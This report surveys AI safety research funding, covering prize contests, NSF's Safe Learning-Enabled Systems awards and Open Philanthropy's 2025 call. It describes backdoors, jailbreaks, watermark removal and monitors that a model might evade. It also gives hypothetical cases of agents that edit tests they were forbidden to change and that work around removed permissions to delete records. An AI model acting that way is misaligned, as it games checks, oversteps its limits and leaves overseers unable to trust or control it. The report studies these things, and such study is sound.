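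The odds also discouraged anyone who needed the money. SafeBench had about 100 entries, and its prizes averaged about $2,500 per entry. Cybench has 27 authors, so an equal split of its first prize would come to about $1,850 each. A researcher could sensibly hire a student with one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, but not on the chance of a SafeBench prize, so established labs and people with other jobs had an advantage.

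The Trojan Detection Challenge tried to reduce the advantage of teams with more computing power by barring entrants in the detection and analysis tracks from training extra infected networks. The organizers enforced this through an honor system and by checking the winners' code. Teams could also apply for $100 in computing credits, and the best team with credits in each of the first four tracks could win $500, according to the challenge's *Prizes*. First-place teams were invited to co-author a paper about the contest, which may be worth more to an academic than $5,000.

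Prize contests also need known correct answers to score entries against. The organizers of the trojan contest could score every entry because they had planted the trojans themselves. Poser similarly provides 324 pairs of models, each with one model that behaves well and one trained to misbehave when it is unlikely to be caught. Nobody has such answers for a model that acquired a bad goal by accident, so it is much easier to run a contest on resisting attacks. Even when the answers are known, entrants may do well on the test without solving the underlying problem. Most of the trojan contest's winners used different methods for different types of image and network, and Mazeika and colleagues could not say whether a single method would do as well.

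### Did newcomers enter?

The team that won the trojan contest's main track came from Exness, an online trading company, and beat specialists by calculating simple statistics about each network's internal settings. Perez and Ribeiro also worked at a company, and Igor Ivanov is the sole author of BioLP-bench. A participant, ndurner, wrote in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that OpenAI's 2025 contest to find flaws in its gpt-oss models drew more than 600 submissions "despite slim odds of winning".

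Many winners were already in the field. Chaowei Xiao, who co-wrote JailBreakV, had received an Open Philanthropy robustness grant in 2022, and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote AgentDojo, had spent years breaking published defenses. The Purdue and Rutgers team took two second places in the trojan contest by combining existing detectors. All ten teams in Amazon's competition came from universities. The Czech Technical University in Prague, whose team won $100,000 for second place among the defenders, said that more than 90 universities had competed.

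The prizes also produced less research than their entry counts suggest. Of the 193 teams that joined the trojan contest, 123 never submitted anything. The Gray Swan contest drew far more people, but many competed under pseudonyms, and entrants contributed attacks, which researchers at Gray Swan and the UK institute then turned into a benchmark. No sponsor seems to have published how many entrants went on to do safety research.

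## The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, 2022 to 2025

Early in 2022, some AI safety researchers organized people to suggest AI safety as a topic for NSF's Convergence Accelerator, one of the agency's smaller programs. NSF had asked the public which topics the program should fund in 2023, with a deadline of February 28, and the researchers saw this as a way to get more grants from the agency.

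### The argument over government money

The campaign divided people who worked on AI safety, and they argued about it on online forums. Supporters wanted the money but thought the field would benefit more from the change in its status. Private donors paid for almost all AI safety research at the time, and universities treat an NSF grant as a sign that a subject is legitimate. That recognition might draw a much larger number of able academics to the problem, and people working on policy could cite research from outside their own circle. Supporters also noted that the federal government's 2019 plan for AI research already mentioned badly specified goals and value alignment.

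Critics replied that donors had money but were struggling to find enough good applicants. NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, but its Convergence Accelerator had only about $12.5 million. One critic thought NSF was unlikely to spend even 2% of its budget, or $170 million, on AI safety, and that private donors could fund the work if researchers wrote enough good proposals to use that much.

Critics also worried that NSF's reviewers, even if highly qualified, might know little about the risks from advanced AI. Because NSF took more than six months to decide, the strongest safety researchers might keep applying to private donors. Most of the grants would then go to academics in neighboring fields who could relabel their existing work as safety research, which would dilute the field. Some feared that many papers that missed the point would make the subject less credible to policymakers. Others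 feared that if the field became mainstream too early, its current ideas would become entrenched and better ones would spread slowly.

One participant, who leaned slightly against the campaign, guessed that much of the money would fund pointless work and a smaller amount would fund very valuable work, while the field grew and became more diverse. A supporter suggested asking NSF to fund only interpretability, because a concrete, experimental subject would be harder to dilute.

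NSF took up AI safety through another program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which had a much broader scope. NSF posted the call on February 27, 2023. A supporter who announced the call to AI safety researchers said it had taken a year of negotiation. The Convergence Accelerator had not yet chosen its topics, so the public campaign did not lead directly to SLES, though it may have helped.

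NSF planned to spend $20 million on the program, split evenly over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers, so NSF presumably had to find the other $15 million. The critics were right about the scale, since $10 million a year is about 0.12% of $8.5 billion. But it was a lot of money for the field, as one estimate at the time put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million.

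Open Philanthropy could have given its $5 million directly to researchers, as it had done with a similar amount for robustness in 2021. It said only that the money would support foundational research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. The most likely reasons for going through NSF are legitimacy and access to more academics, because the program could have made grants without a philanthropist's money.

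### What NSF meant by safety

The National Science Foundation opened the call by saying that safety requires systems to withstand extreme events, and requires people to monitor them for abnormal behavior. Those aims match the first two headings of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", robustness and monitoring. NSF then gave five examples of what it meant by safety. The self-driving car can illustrate each of them:

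| NSF's example | What it might mean for the car |
|---|---|
| Robustness | It stays in its lane when the camera lens is dirty |
| Reliability amid uncertainty | It slows down when it can't tell whether a shape is a child |
| Resilience to tail risks | It copes when a truck ahead loses its load |
| Safe generalization in unseen domains | It drives safely in a city it has never visited |
| Reliability under human error | It copes when a passenger opens a door in traffic |

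Nearly all of these examples concern unfamiliar conditions or rare events, though NSF said the list was not complete. Elsewhere, NSF divided undesirable behavior into overt blunders, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and silent failures. A system fails silently if it reports unjustified confidence under unfamiliar conditions, or if it competently achieves an objective that nobody intended. The second kind of silent failure is misalignment, which NSF mentioned once, in the introduction, but not in the examples, the exclusions or the review criteria.

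NSF also said that the usual practice of scoring a model on a fixed set of examples was not enough, because it gives limited assurance about conditions the set does not include. But NSF doubted that anyone could verify a system's behavior for every possible input. It suggested that researchers instead systematically generate test data from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" environments. For example, developers would test a car extensively in heavy rain but would not have to prove that it could handle every condition.

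NSF also invited proposals on interpretability as a way to find unexpected behavior that external testing would miss. Applicants could propose ways to improve a system by changing its internal logic directly. A lab could therefore have applied to look for hidden goals inside a language model, especially since NSF accepted work on general-purpose systems that others would later adapt to many uses.

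NSF would consider the program a success if future developers could explain informally why a system was safe in unpredictable environments, then support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This goal is much looser than GARD's numerical targets. It suits a program that covers many kinds of system, but it would make failure hard to demonstrate.

NSF's objective was to design systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence", but people tended to describe the call as being about robustness or changing data. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), which lists federal research programs on robustness, repeats NSF's phrase almost exactly but replaces "safety" with "safety and robustness". Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for information and intelligent systems, told Federal News Network that the challenge was to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data.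 He compared it with bridges and airplanes, whose engineers must plan for metal fatigue. His example of a bad outcome was a face recognition system that works well after training on 120 varied faces, then gets worse when someone adds 10,000 white faces.

### Four sections and one formula

Every proposal had to include four labeled sections within its 15 pages. Imagine that a lab wanted to work on the car that obeys the speed limit only when its passenger is awake:

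- **Components.** The lab would describe the learned driving program and explain why the car needs one.
- **Rationale.** It would state in plain language what safety means here, for example that the car never goes more than 2 mph over the limit, and why this matters.
- **Safety Plan.** It would list the conditions under which the promise holds, such as the car having an accurate map of speed limits. It would also propose a tool for checking how well the car keeps the promise.
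- **Validation.** It would plan rigorous tests in simulation, on prototypes and on a working vehicle, which could be a small-scale one.

The rationale had to be "end-to-end", so the guarantee had to cover the whole system's behavior. A proof about a self-driving car's camera software would not be enough, since the car might read every sign correctly and still speed.

A device that cuts a self-driving car's power at the speed limit would prevent speeding whether the car had misread a sign or had learned to speed when unobserved. The engineers would not need to know which. Researchers funded by SLES could therefore guard against some misaligned behavior without studying a system's goals. But someone would first have to write down what the system must not do, which is much easier for a car's speed than for a general-purpose assistant.

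The promise also depends on the listed conditions. Let $U$ mean that the system behaves unsafely, and let $A$ mean that the conditions hold. Then:

$$\Pr(U)\ \le\ \Pr(U\mid A)+\Pr(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a lab proves that a car fails on at most one dry trip in a million, and one trip in ten is wet. The formula then guarantees only that the car fails on no more than about 10% of all trips, because the proof does not cover the wet ones. NSF required applicants to identify their conditions but did not explicitly require them to estimate how often those conditions would hold. Runtime monitors, which NSF also encouraged, could help by detecting when the conditions do not hold.

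NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 and Synergy grants of up to $1.5 million. Only Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each deadline, which would total $10 million if every award were the maximum size.

### What NSF would not fund

NSF ruled out projects that used learning-enabled systems without studying their safety, and projects that applied existing machine learning methods without considering safety characteristics. It listed robustness, tail risks, uncertainty and changing conditions as examples of these characteristics.

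The program also ruled out work that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Some AI safety researchers took this to mean that NSF would not pay for research that made AI more capable, the rule Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed. One reader pointed out that the exclusion was narrower, since a project that helped a model understand its own situation could make the model more dangerous without improving its accuracy on standard tasks.

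The last exclusion reads, "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". GARD had funded such research, and NSF gave no reason for excluding it. NSF may have wanted to avoid funding the same work twice, since its cybersecurity program already paid for research on attacks, including the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning.

Despite the exclusion, projects could still simulate an adversary to find rare failures, a use that Carlini and colleagues had defended in 2019. This is roughly why one of the first SLES projects has "Adversarial" in its title.

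### How NSF chose

Besides intellectual merit and broader impacts, reviewers had to judge the four required sections, considering whether the learned components suited the system, why its safety properties were critical, how the applicants would establish them, and whether the validation plan would work. None of these criteria required applicants to explain how their research would reduce the risk from more capable AI, which Open Philanthropy had asked for in its 2021 alignment call.

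Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could read the proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries, and NSF would later share information from grantees' progress reports with them. Employees of the two organizations could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF limited each researcher to one proposal per deadline and two awards over the life of the program.

After the first round, one researcher surveying the field for people worried about advanced AI thought that only one of the NSF recipients, Sharon Li of Wisconsin, was doing relevant work. Another thought that most of the projects were potentially relevant, partly because Open Philanthropy's staff would not have picked many irrelevant ones. But the staff could only observe, so their involvement is weak evidence that the projects were relevant.

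### The first eleven projects

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, two more than it had planned, with an average of about $990,000 each. The descriptions in the last column are condensed from NSF's summaries:

| Project | Universities | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware learning "in the wild" | Wisconsin | Detect data unlike the normal data |
| Vision-based safety supervisor | Princeton | Monitor robots and cars, and intervene when necessary |
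| Learning-enabled power systems | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep power systems safe in rare or unexpected events |
| Distributional reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Give safety guarantees for learning by trial and error |
| Specification-guided reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | Train with precise safety guarantees |
| Guaranteed tubes | Illinois, South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes |
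| Offline design and online adaptation | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balance safety against learning in unknown environments |
| CRASH | Virginia | Stress test self-driving software and repair it |
| Qualitative and quantitative assessment | Nebraska, Augusta | Verify autonomous systems in uncertain environments |
| Generative AI safety | Harvard | Keep systems like ChatGPT to their intended behavior |
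| AI-based sequential generation | UCLA, Illinois | Assess and enforce safety constraints |

Only the last two projects are about generative AI. Eight of the others concern control, robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Wisconsin's project, on detecting unfamiliar data, could apply to many kinds of model.

Most of the summaries discuss unfamiliar conditions or rare events. Only the summaries of the two generative AI projects mention a system's intended behavior or its fit with human values, and UCLA and Illinois list values alongside bias, unexpected failures and public trust. None of the 11 summaries includes a planned defense against attackers. The awards therefore match the call's notions of safety much better than they match its single phrase about unintended objectives.

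One would also expect this if the money went mainly to people who already did this kind of work. Naira Hovakimyan, who led the "guaranteed tubes" project, had supervised one of its collaborators when he or she was a postdoctoral researcher, according to a university article by Tucker. Hovakimyan called the award "very prestigious", which is some evidence for the supporters' claim that NSF money would give the subject status.

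GRASP, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics lab, announced its two awards in two articles by Mallon. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the Foundation project by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas on offline design and online adaptation. The companion article covers the Synergy project involving Dinesh Jayaraman, on specification-guided reinforcement learning. Both articles begin with the spread of AI since the release of ChatGPT, although neither project is mainly about chatbots.

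### What a guarantee looks like

The title of Jayaraman's project includes the word "conformal", which refers to a way of putting a reliable margin around a model's predictions. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a wall, and engineers measure how wrong the estimate is in 99 trials. They arrange the errors from smallest to largest and find that the 95th is 40 centimeters. If the next trial is like the others, the estimate will be within 40 centimeters of the truth with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for $n$ trials and an accepted failure rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position

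$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

in the ordered list. Here that is $100\times 0.95=95$. The calculation works however complicated the model is, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

The 95% guarantee has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It requires the next trial to come from the same conditions as the first 99, so distribution shift can make the margin useless. It is also an average, so all the failures could happen in front of glass walls, making the robot safe in most rooms and dangerous in a few. An engineer can reduce $\alpha$, but that takes more trials and a wider margin, and a robot with a very wide margin may not go through doors.

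### The second round

Littman and others at NSF closed the second competition in January 2024. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda for a February 2025 meeting of grantees, lists 21 short talks by SLES researchers. Nine of the talks match no first-round project, so they probably describe second-round awards. NSF had planned nine awards for that round, but the talks may not cover all of them, since Princeton's first-round project had no talk.

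| Researcher | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas Malikopoulos | Cornell | Combining two approaches to learned control |
| Tianyi Zhang | Purdue | Testing and debugging self-driving cars in near-collisions |
| Momotaz Begum | New Hampshire | Robots that help older people live at home |
| Lars Lindemann | Southern California | Groups of learning machines that work together |
| Sandhya Saisubramanian | Oregon State | Matching robots' behavior to human norms |
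| Daniel Brown | Utah | Guarantees for learned rewards and behavior |
| Han Zhao | Illinois | Editing large models |
| Hanghang Tong | Illinois | Networks that learn from connected data |
| Xueru Zhang | Ohio State | Long-term effects of algorithms on people |

Six of the nine projects still concerned robots, vehicles, control or reinforcement learning, counting Brown's, whose title suggests reinforcement learning. But the mix had changed a little. Saisubramanian and Brown both worked on the part of alignment that roboticists can study in a laboratory, the gap between what people want and the objectives a system learns.

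CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, lists Purdue's award and a Georgia Tech award for the same project as Malikopoulos's, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records an award of $1,499,417 from August 2024, $583 below the Synergy limit.

The Georgia Tech abstract on CPS-VO, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, is the clearest sign of applicants borrowing the funder's words. It repeats verbatim the statement in NSF's call that "such static coverage provides only limited assurance when exposed to unprecedented conditions". Its opening, about systems that are rapidly growing in size and need to be robust to extreme events, also follows NSF's opening. The project uses control theory,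 multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification. The project leader's listed expertise includes reinforcement learning, control theory and assured autonomy.

Copying a call's introduction is weaker evidence of relabeling than it seems, because applicants have every reason to show reviewers that a project fits. The more important question is whether the research plan would have been different without the call, and readers can't determine that from an abstract.

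### Proving things about a small racing car

The Nebraska and Augusta project is typical of the verification work in the program. In Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, safety means that interactions between learned components and the physical world don't cause accidents, such as hitting a pedestrian. The researchers would assess systems with both yes-or-no answers and numbers, such as the probability that a system meets its requirements.

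To get these answers, they planned a language called probabilistic star temporal logic. A temporal logic lets engineers write requirements about events over time, for example "after the car detects a cyclist, it stays at least two meters away until it has passed". The new language would also represent uncertainty about the surroundings and the learned components. If the cyclist's position is uncertain, a yes-or-no check may show only that a collision is possible. A numerical check could give the probability that the car meets the requirement, such as 99.9%, and engineers could then decide whether that was high enough.

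The researchers would test the method on F1Tenth, a platform of small autonomous cars, and on its simulator. By the 2025 meeting, Dung Hoang Tran of Nebraska was presenting the logic as a way to verify learning-enabled systems. The logic deals with accidents that people can describe in advance. For a car, these would include a great deal of what matters, since people agree on dangers such as hitting cyclists.

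### Robots that surprise people

*No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) starts from behavior that nobody had thought to forbid. For instance, a self-driving car might swerve dangerously to avoid traffic cones because it never learned an unwritten norm that its designers expected it to follow, such as not endangering other drivers to avoid a cone.

One of the team's four lines of work in progress used deontic logic, the logic of what an agent must or may do, to build norms into training. The team expected this to produce a robot guaranteed to follow the norms it was given while carrying out a separate mission. Someone would still have to give the robot the right norms, so the project also aimed to generate norms the engineers would not have expected, before the robot went into use.

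A second line of work produced MAPLE, a method for learning a person's preferences that the team published at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025. It keeps a set of guesses about what a person wants and updates them after each answer. For a simplified example, suppose a delivery robot thinks it equally likely that its owner cares most about speed or about staying off the grass. It shows two routes and asks which is better. An owner who cares about the grass would choose the longer, paved route 90% of the time, and one who cares about speed would choose it 20% of the time. If the owner chooses the paved route, the probability that the owner cares most about the grass becomes

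$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2}\approx 0.82$$

MAPLE also uses a language model to learn from the person's explanations, so "I don't want tracks on the lawn" can count for more than a choice alone. It looks for questions that are easy to answer and reduce its uncertainty. Saisubramanian and colleagues reported that it needed less feedback and came closer to people's real preferences, but they gave no figures in their presentation.

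They also reported a navigation system, CREStE, that uses a camera, depth information and GPS to predict a map of which areas a robot should prefer. They trained it partly on counterfactual demonstrations, which show it alternatives to the route a person would choose. They tested it on a two-kilometer autonomous run through a city, which is a reasonable demonstration but provides little evidence about rare failures.

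This project is closer to alignment than most of the others, because the robot learns what to value from people. The project does not address a robot that understands people's preferences but works around them, a failure Open Philanthropy described in 2021.

### Generative models and changing people

Harvard's project had the most ambitious goal in the first round. NSF said that the researchers would provide theoretical assurances that generative AI systems "will not stray from their intended behavior". At the 2025 meeting, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard presented much more specific work, "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets people recognize a model's output as AI-generated. A strong watermark would be one that cannot be removed without ruining the text or picture. Zhang argued that an attacker who can make small changes without reducing quality can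 keep making them until the pattern is gone.

The result is useful to anyone who hoped to identify AI-generated text reliably, and it is a safety result in that it rules out a safeguard. But it concerns someone deliberately trying to defeat that safeguard, which is close to the subject NSF had excluded. The UCLA and Illinois project also moved toward robustness. Its title was about safety constraints, but the talk by Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA was called "Formal and Empirical Robustness of Sequential Generative Models".

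In the second round, Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, worked on changing large models after training. His method begins with a trained model whose internal settings are $\theta_{\text{pre}}$. Developers train copies of it further on separate tasks, and copy $i$ ends up with settings $\theta_i$. The difference is called a task vector:

$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

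Developers can then add a weighted mixture of these differences to the original model:

$$\theta_m=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i \alpha_i\tau_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

If one copy has learned to translate and another to summarize, giving each a weight of 0.5 may produce a single model that does both. Suppose a setting is 2.0 in the original, 2.6 in the translator and 1.8 in the summarizer. In the merged model, it is $2.0+0.5(0.6)+0.5(-0.2)=2.2$.

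Merging by itself gives a model more abilities, and a strict reader of NSF's rule about ordinary performance might object to it. The safety argument is that researchers who can find where a model stores a piece of information may be able to change it without retraining the whole model. NSF had specifically asked for ways to adapt a system's internal logic, so the project fits the call, but whether it makes models safer depends on which edits people make.

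*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) covered groups of intelligent machines, such as cars on a road or robots in a warehouse. "Neurosymbolic" means combining neural networks with explicit rules. Its other examples were wildfire prevention and earthquake recovery, where conditions are unlikely to match the training data.

*Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (Zhang, 2025) studies distribution shift caused by the model itself, whereas the causes are usually unrelated to the model. If developers train a model $f_t$ on data from a population $P_t$, people respond to its decisions and become a different population, $P_{t+1}$, so using the model makes it out of date. In one example, people altered their information to qualify for a social welfare program in Colombia. A test on the previous year's applicants would have missed this, since nobody had yet learned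 what the system rewarded.

### What the grantees thought was missing

The February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania was both the annual meeting for SLES grantees and a workshop for other researchers. The ASSET Center, Penn's center for trustworthy AI, said the meeting would cover themes from the wider AI safety community "to broaden the scope of SLES".

According to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), most of the program's researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so the organizers also invited experts in machine learning theory and people who were trying to make language models more factual and logical. The organizers said that safe operation of robots and control systems had been the catalyst for the program, and that safety was just as important for chatbots and medical recommendations but harder to define.

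The participants found three main ways to define safety. It can concern the state of a system, as when a drone must not hit the ceiling. It can concern adversaries, when a system has to resist attack. Or it can concern the people who interact with the system. Under the third definition, participants thought a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. That would include a car that obeys the speed limit only because its passenger is awake. This view is the closest the workshop came to defining misalignment as a safety problem.

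The participants agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory, but it could injure someone in the home of a person who needs assistance. One bad driver does less damage than a fleet of cars with the same faulty software. A funder can't easily write one definition that covers all these cases. The participants wanted new languages for specifying safety that could combine absolute rules with statistical ones.

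Alur and colleagues also objected that in machine learning "safety is often equated with robustness to input perturbations". Like Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, they complained that researchers mostly studied small mathematical changes to images, although practical problems come from rain, fog or people altering a scene.

A working group on analysis compared different kinds of guarantees. Worst-case proofs are the strongest, but they are hard to extend to large systems and require assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better, but can miss rare events and break down when conditions change. The participants also warned that planning for an exaggerated worst case might make a system overly cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow might cause the cars behind it to crash.

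The biggest departure from the 2023 call was a working group on attacks and defenses. Its members discussed getting around language models' safeguards, planting bad examples in training data, and stealing models or private information. They thought researchers had neglected attacks on systems that use tools or control robots, such as planting a backdoor in a robot through its training data. Posters at the meeting included one on jailbreaking robots controlled by language models and another on attacks that exploit sending a model several questions together.

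The group picked four subjects for further study: agents and robots that use tools, interpretability, groups of interacting models, and systems that reason for a long time before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. When agents interact, a mistaken one might persuade the rest, which the participants called "overpersuasion". But agents could also check each other's work and resist an attack together.

NSF had presented interpretability in 2023 as a way to find unexpected behavior. Workshop participants were mainly interested in using it against attackers, though they noted that it could also help attackers. Researchers who know which internal "circuit" a model uses to refuse a request can try to protect it, but an attacker who knows can try to disable it.

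The workshop gave less attention to capable systems that hide their goals. Of the nine example questions in its agenda summary, two are about attacks. None is about detecting whether a system is pursuing an objective its developers did not intend, although NSF had named that failure two years earlier. Researchers could approach the problem indirectly through other questions on the list, such as how to monitor a system for compliance with its requirements.

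Alur and colleagues ended up arguing for more public money. They wrote that companies make safety less of a priority because it is hard to profit from, so academics with government grants should take it on. Supporters in 2022 had made a different case, hoping mainly for legitimacy and more people.

### After the last deadline

The National Science Foundation announced only two deadlines and does not seem to have opened a third round. It now marks the program page as archived. The existing grants continued, and several second-round awards were due to run until at least 2027.

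FindGrants, a commercial site that copies NSF records, lists a later award, 2612141, with the same abstract as the first-round verification project at Nebraska and Augusta. The award is for up to $400,000 and ends on July 31, 2027. NSF award numbers usually begin with the last two digits of the year, so this one probably dates from 2026. NSF often issues a new number when a researcher moves to another university and takes the remaining money along, and that is the most likely explanation here. The abstract still credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy.

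## Philanthropic calls turn toward misalignment, 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, two years after it helped NSF start Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, eight times what it had put toward the NSF program. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it particularly wanted to prepare for AI systems that might "pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people.

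Its 2021 call had also been about alignment, and had no research direction for robustness. The new one had 21 research areas in five clusters, and the first cluster was "adversarial machine learning":

| Cluster | Areas | Marked as favorites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Finding inputs that make a model break its developer's rules |
| Sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | Studying models that pretend to share their trainers' aims |
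| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Reading a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the probability of very rare misbehavior |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | New ideas for aligning superintelligent systems |

Four of the eight favorites were in the adversarial cluster. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned toward subjects its grant evaluators knew well, and it expected to fund some work outside the list. Little in the eligibility rules fit defenses for image classifiers, though the cluster's name might have suggested that such work was welcome.

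### Competent violations

In the first area of the adversarial cluster, applicants would look for inputs on which a language model breaks its developer's rules. Open Philanthropy's detailed guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), limits the search to competent violations, in which the model's actions serve some undesirable goal. Hallucinations, misunderstandings and mistakes made while pursuing a harmless goal do not count. Open Philanthropy conceded that competent violations cannot be sharply separated from these other failures, but it had in mind actions that accomplish a goal at several points in time or across variations in the situation.

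Suppose a company tells an AI agent never to delete customer records, and the agent deletes some. If it misread a folder name, it made a mistake. But suppose deleting old complaints makes the agent's performance report look better. When a researcher renames the folder, the agent finds it again. When the researcher removes its permission to delete files, it asks another program to delete them. Because the agent keeps finding other ways to reach the same result, the researcher has evidence that it is pursuing a goal.

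This standard is stricter than the usual one in research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's refusals. Jailbreak researchers often count an attack as a success if the model complies with a forbidden request or gives one wrong answer.

Open Philanthropy also preferred research on ordinary inputs that accidentally set off misbehavior, which it described as caring more about safety than security. Jailbreaks were still eligible, since a model can competently pursue a harmful goal that a user gives it. DARPA had required GARD proposals to involve an attacker, while NSF had excluded research on securing systems against attackers.

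It also favored research on whether a model would keep a rule its developers had trained into it over research on rules added in the prompt. Prompt injection, the subject of Microsoft's contest, was therefore a weaker fit.

Finding unprovoked failures is difficult because researchers tend to write their test inputs with the failure in mind. Open Philanthropy suggested searching records of real use with the deliberate attacks removed, or looking for inputs with low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives every word in a sentence a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. A limit on perplexity would screen out attacks that consist of random-looking characters. It probably wouldn't screen out the bedtime-story trick that Carlini described, because the trick uses ordinary sentences and perplexity doesn't measure whether the writer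 meant harm.

### Old methods with a new target

The rest of the cluster borrowed heavily from earlier robustness research. GARD treated a backdoor as something an enemy might plant in a classifier. Open Philanthropy also considered this threat, but it wanted researchers to plant backdoors in language models mainly as practice for dealing with misalignment. If a safety method can't find or fix a model that someone deliberately built to misbehave, it may not work on one that developed a bad goal by accident.

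The researchers playing the attacker would have complete control of the model's internal settings. Open Philanthropy liked the idea of using a distribution shift as the trigger instead of a particular phrase. For example, a model might behave well on any text written before 2024 and misbehave on anything later, so developers who tested it only on older text would find nothing wrong.

Another favorite area was called "alternatives to adversarial training". Open Philanthropy's complaint about adversarial training was close to DARPA's in 2019: for language models, it works poorly on new kinds of attack and makes the model less capable. One alternative is latent adversarial training. The first part of a network, $h$, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called activations, and the remaining part, $g$, turns those into an answer. In the formula by Mądry and colleagues, the attacker changes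 the input. Here, the attacker changes the activations by an amount $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. In simplified form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Developers look for an internal state in which the model would misbehave and train it to behave well there, so they don't have to find an actual sentence that makes it misbehave. This method is similar to Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, which Open Philanthropy recommended as further reading.

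The method may miss inputs that cause rare and terrible behavior, because they may put the model in an internal state far from any seen in training, outside the limit $\varepsilon$. If developers raise $\varepsilon$ to cover that state, they also include states that no real input would produce. Open Philanthropy suggested letting the limit differ by direction. If real activations typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, a single limit of 1 is too tight for the first and too loose for the second.

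Proposals in this area had to improve a single model's worst behavior. Those that added a second model to monitor the first were not eligible, because the monitor would have defects too, and an attacker or the monitored model might learn to evade it. NSF, though, had encouraged monitors. Applicants could study monitors under another listed area, control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would stop a model that was trying to sabotage its developers.

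The fourth cluster included tail risk. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to estimate the probability of a particular rare output when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Researchers would use what they know about the structure of the model's activations. If this worked, developers could estimate how likely a rare failure is without running a huge number of trials.

### Three proposals under two calls

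Three imaginary proposals would have fared very differently with Open Philanthropy and NSF:

| Proposal | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An image classifier that copes with noise | Very unlikely | Possible, as part of a larger system |
| A chatbot that hallucinates less | Unlikely without a different research question | Depends on the method |
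| A study of agents that break rules unprompted | A favorite topic | Possible, with a safety plan added |

An image classifier that mistakes a grainy photo of a dog for a cat isn't pursuing any goal, and no variation of the experiment would reveal one. NSF would have been more interested, because noise from a dirty camera is a changing condition. But NSF wanted an end-to-end account of safety, so the lab would have had to put the classifier in a system such as a delivery robot and show that the whole robot stays out of traffic. NSF would have excluded a method that mainly raised accuracy on ordinary photos.

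Open Philanthropy named hallucination as a failure that does not count as a competent violation. The lab could instead have asked whether human raters' rewards for confident answers lead the chatbot to state things it has internally marked as false. That might fit the area on AI systems that trick their raters, but it would be a different experiment, since the lab would need evidence of what the chatbot had worked out internally. With NSF, the lab could have proposed to teach the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know, because NSF's list of silent failures included unjustified confidence. A proposal only to make the chatbot more accurate would probably have conflicted with the rule about ordinary performance.

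Suppose a researcher asks agents to repair a program and forbids them to change the tests that check it, but some agents change the tests anyway. A study of this behavior is close to what Open Philanthropy most wanted, and the researcher would not have to propose a remedy. NSF had also mentioned systems that competently achieve unintended objectives, and its exclusion of adversaries would not apply because nobody is attacking. But documenting the behavior would not have met NSF's requirements for a safety plan and validation. The researcher would have had to add something like a safeguard that stops agents from changing the tests, along with evidence that it works.

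Open Philanthropy did fund a project resembling the third proposal. Ohio State University's data analytics institute, TDAI (2025), reported that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants under the call. One was to study computer-use agents, which operate a computer on someone's behalf and can go against the user's intentions even when the input is harmless. The other was to study reasoning difficulties and other limitations of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The second project sounds closer to the study of mistakes, so Open Philanthropy evidently did not apply the competence rule to every area.

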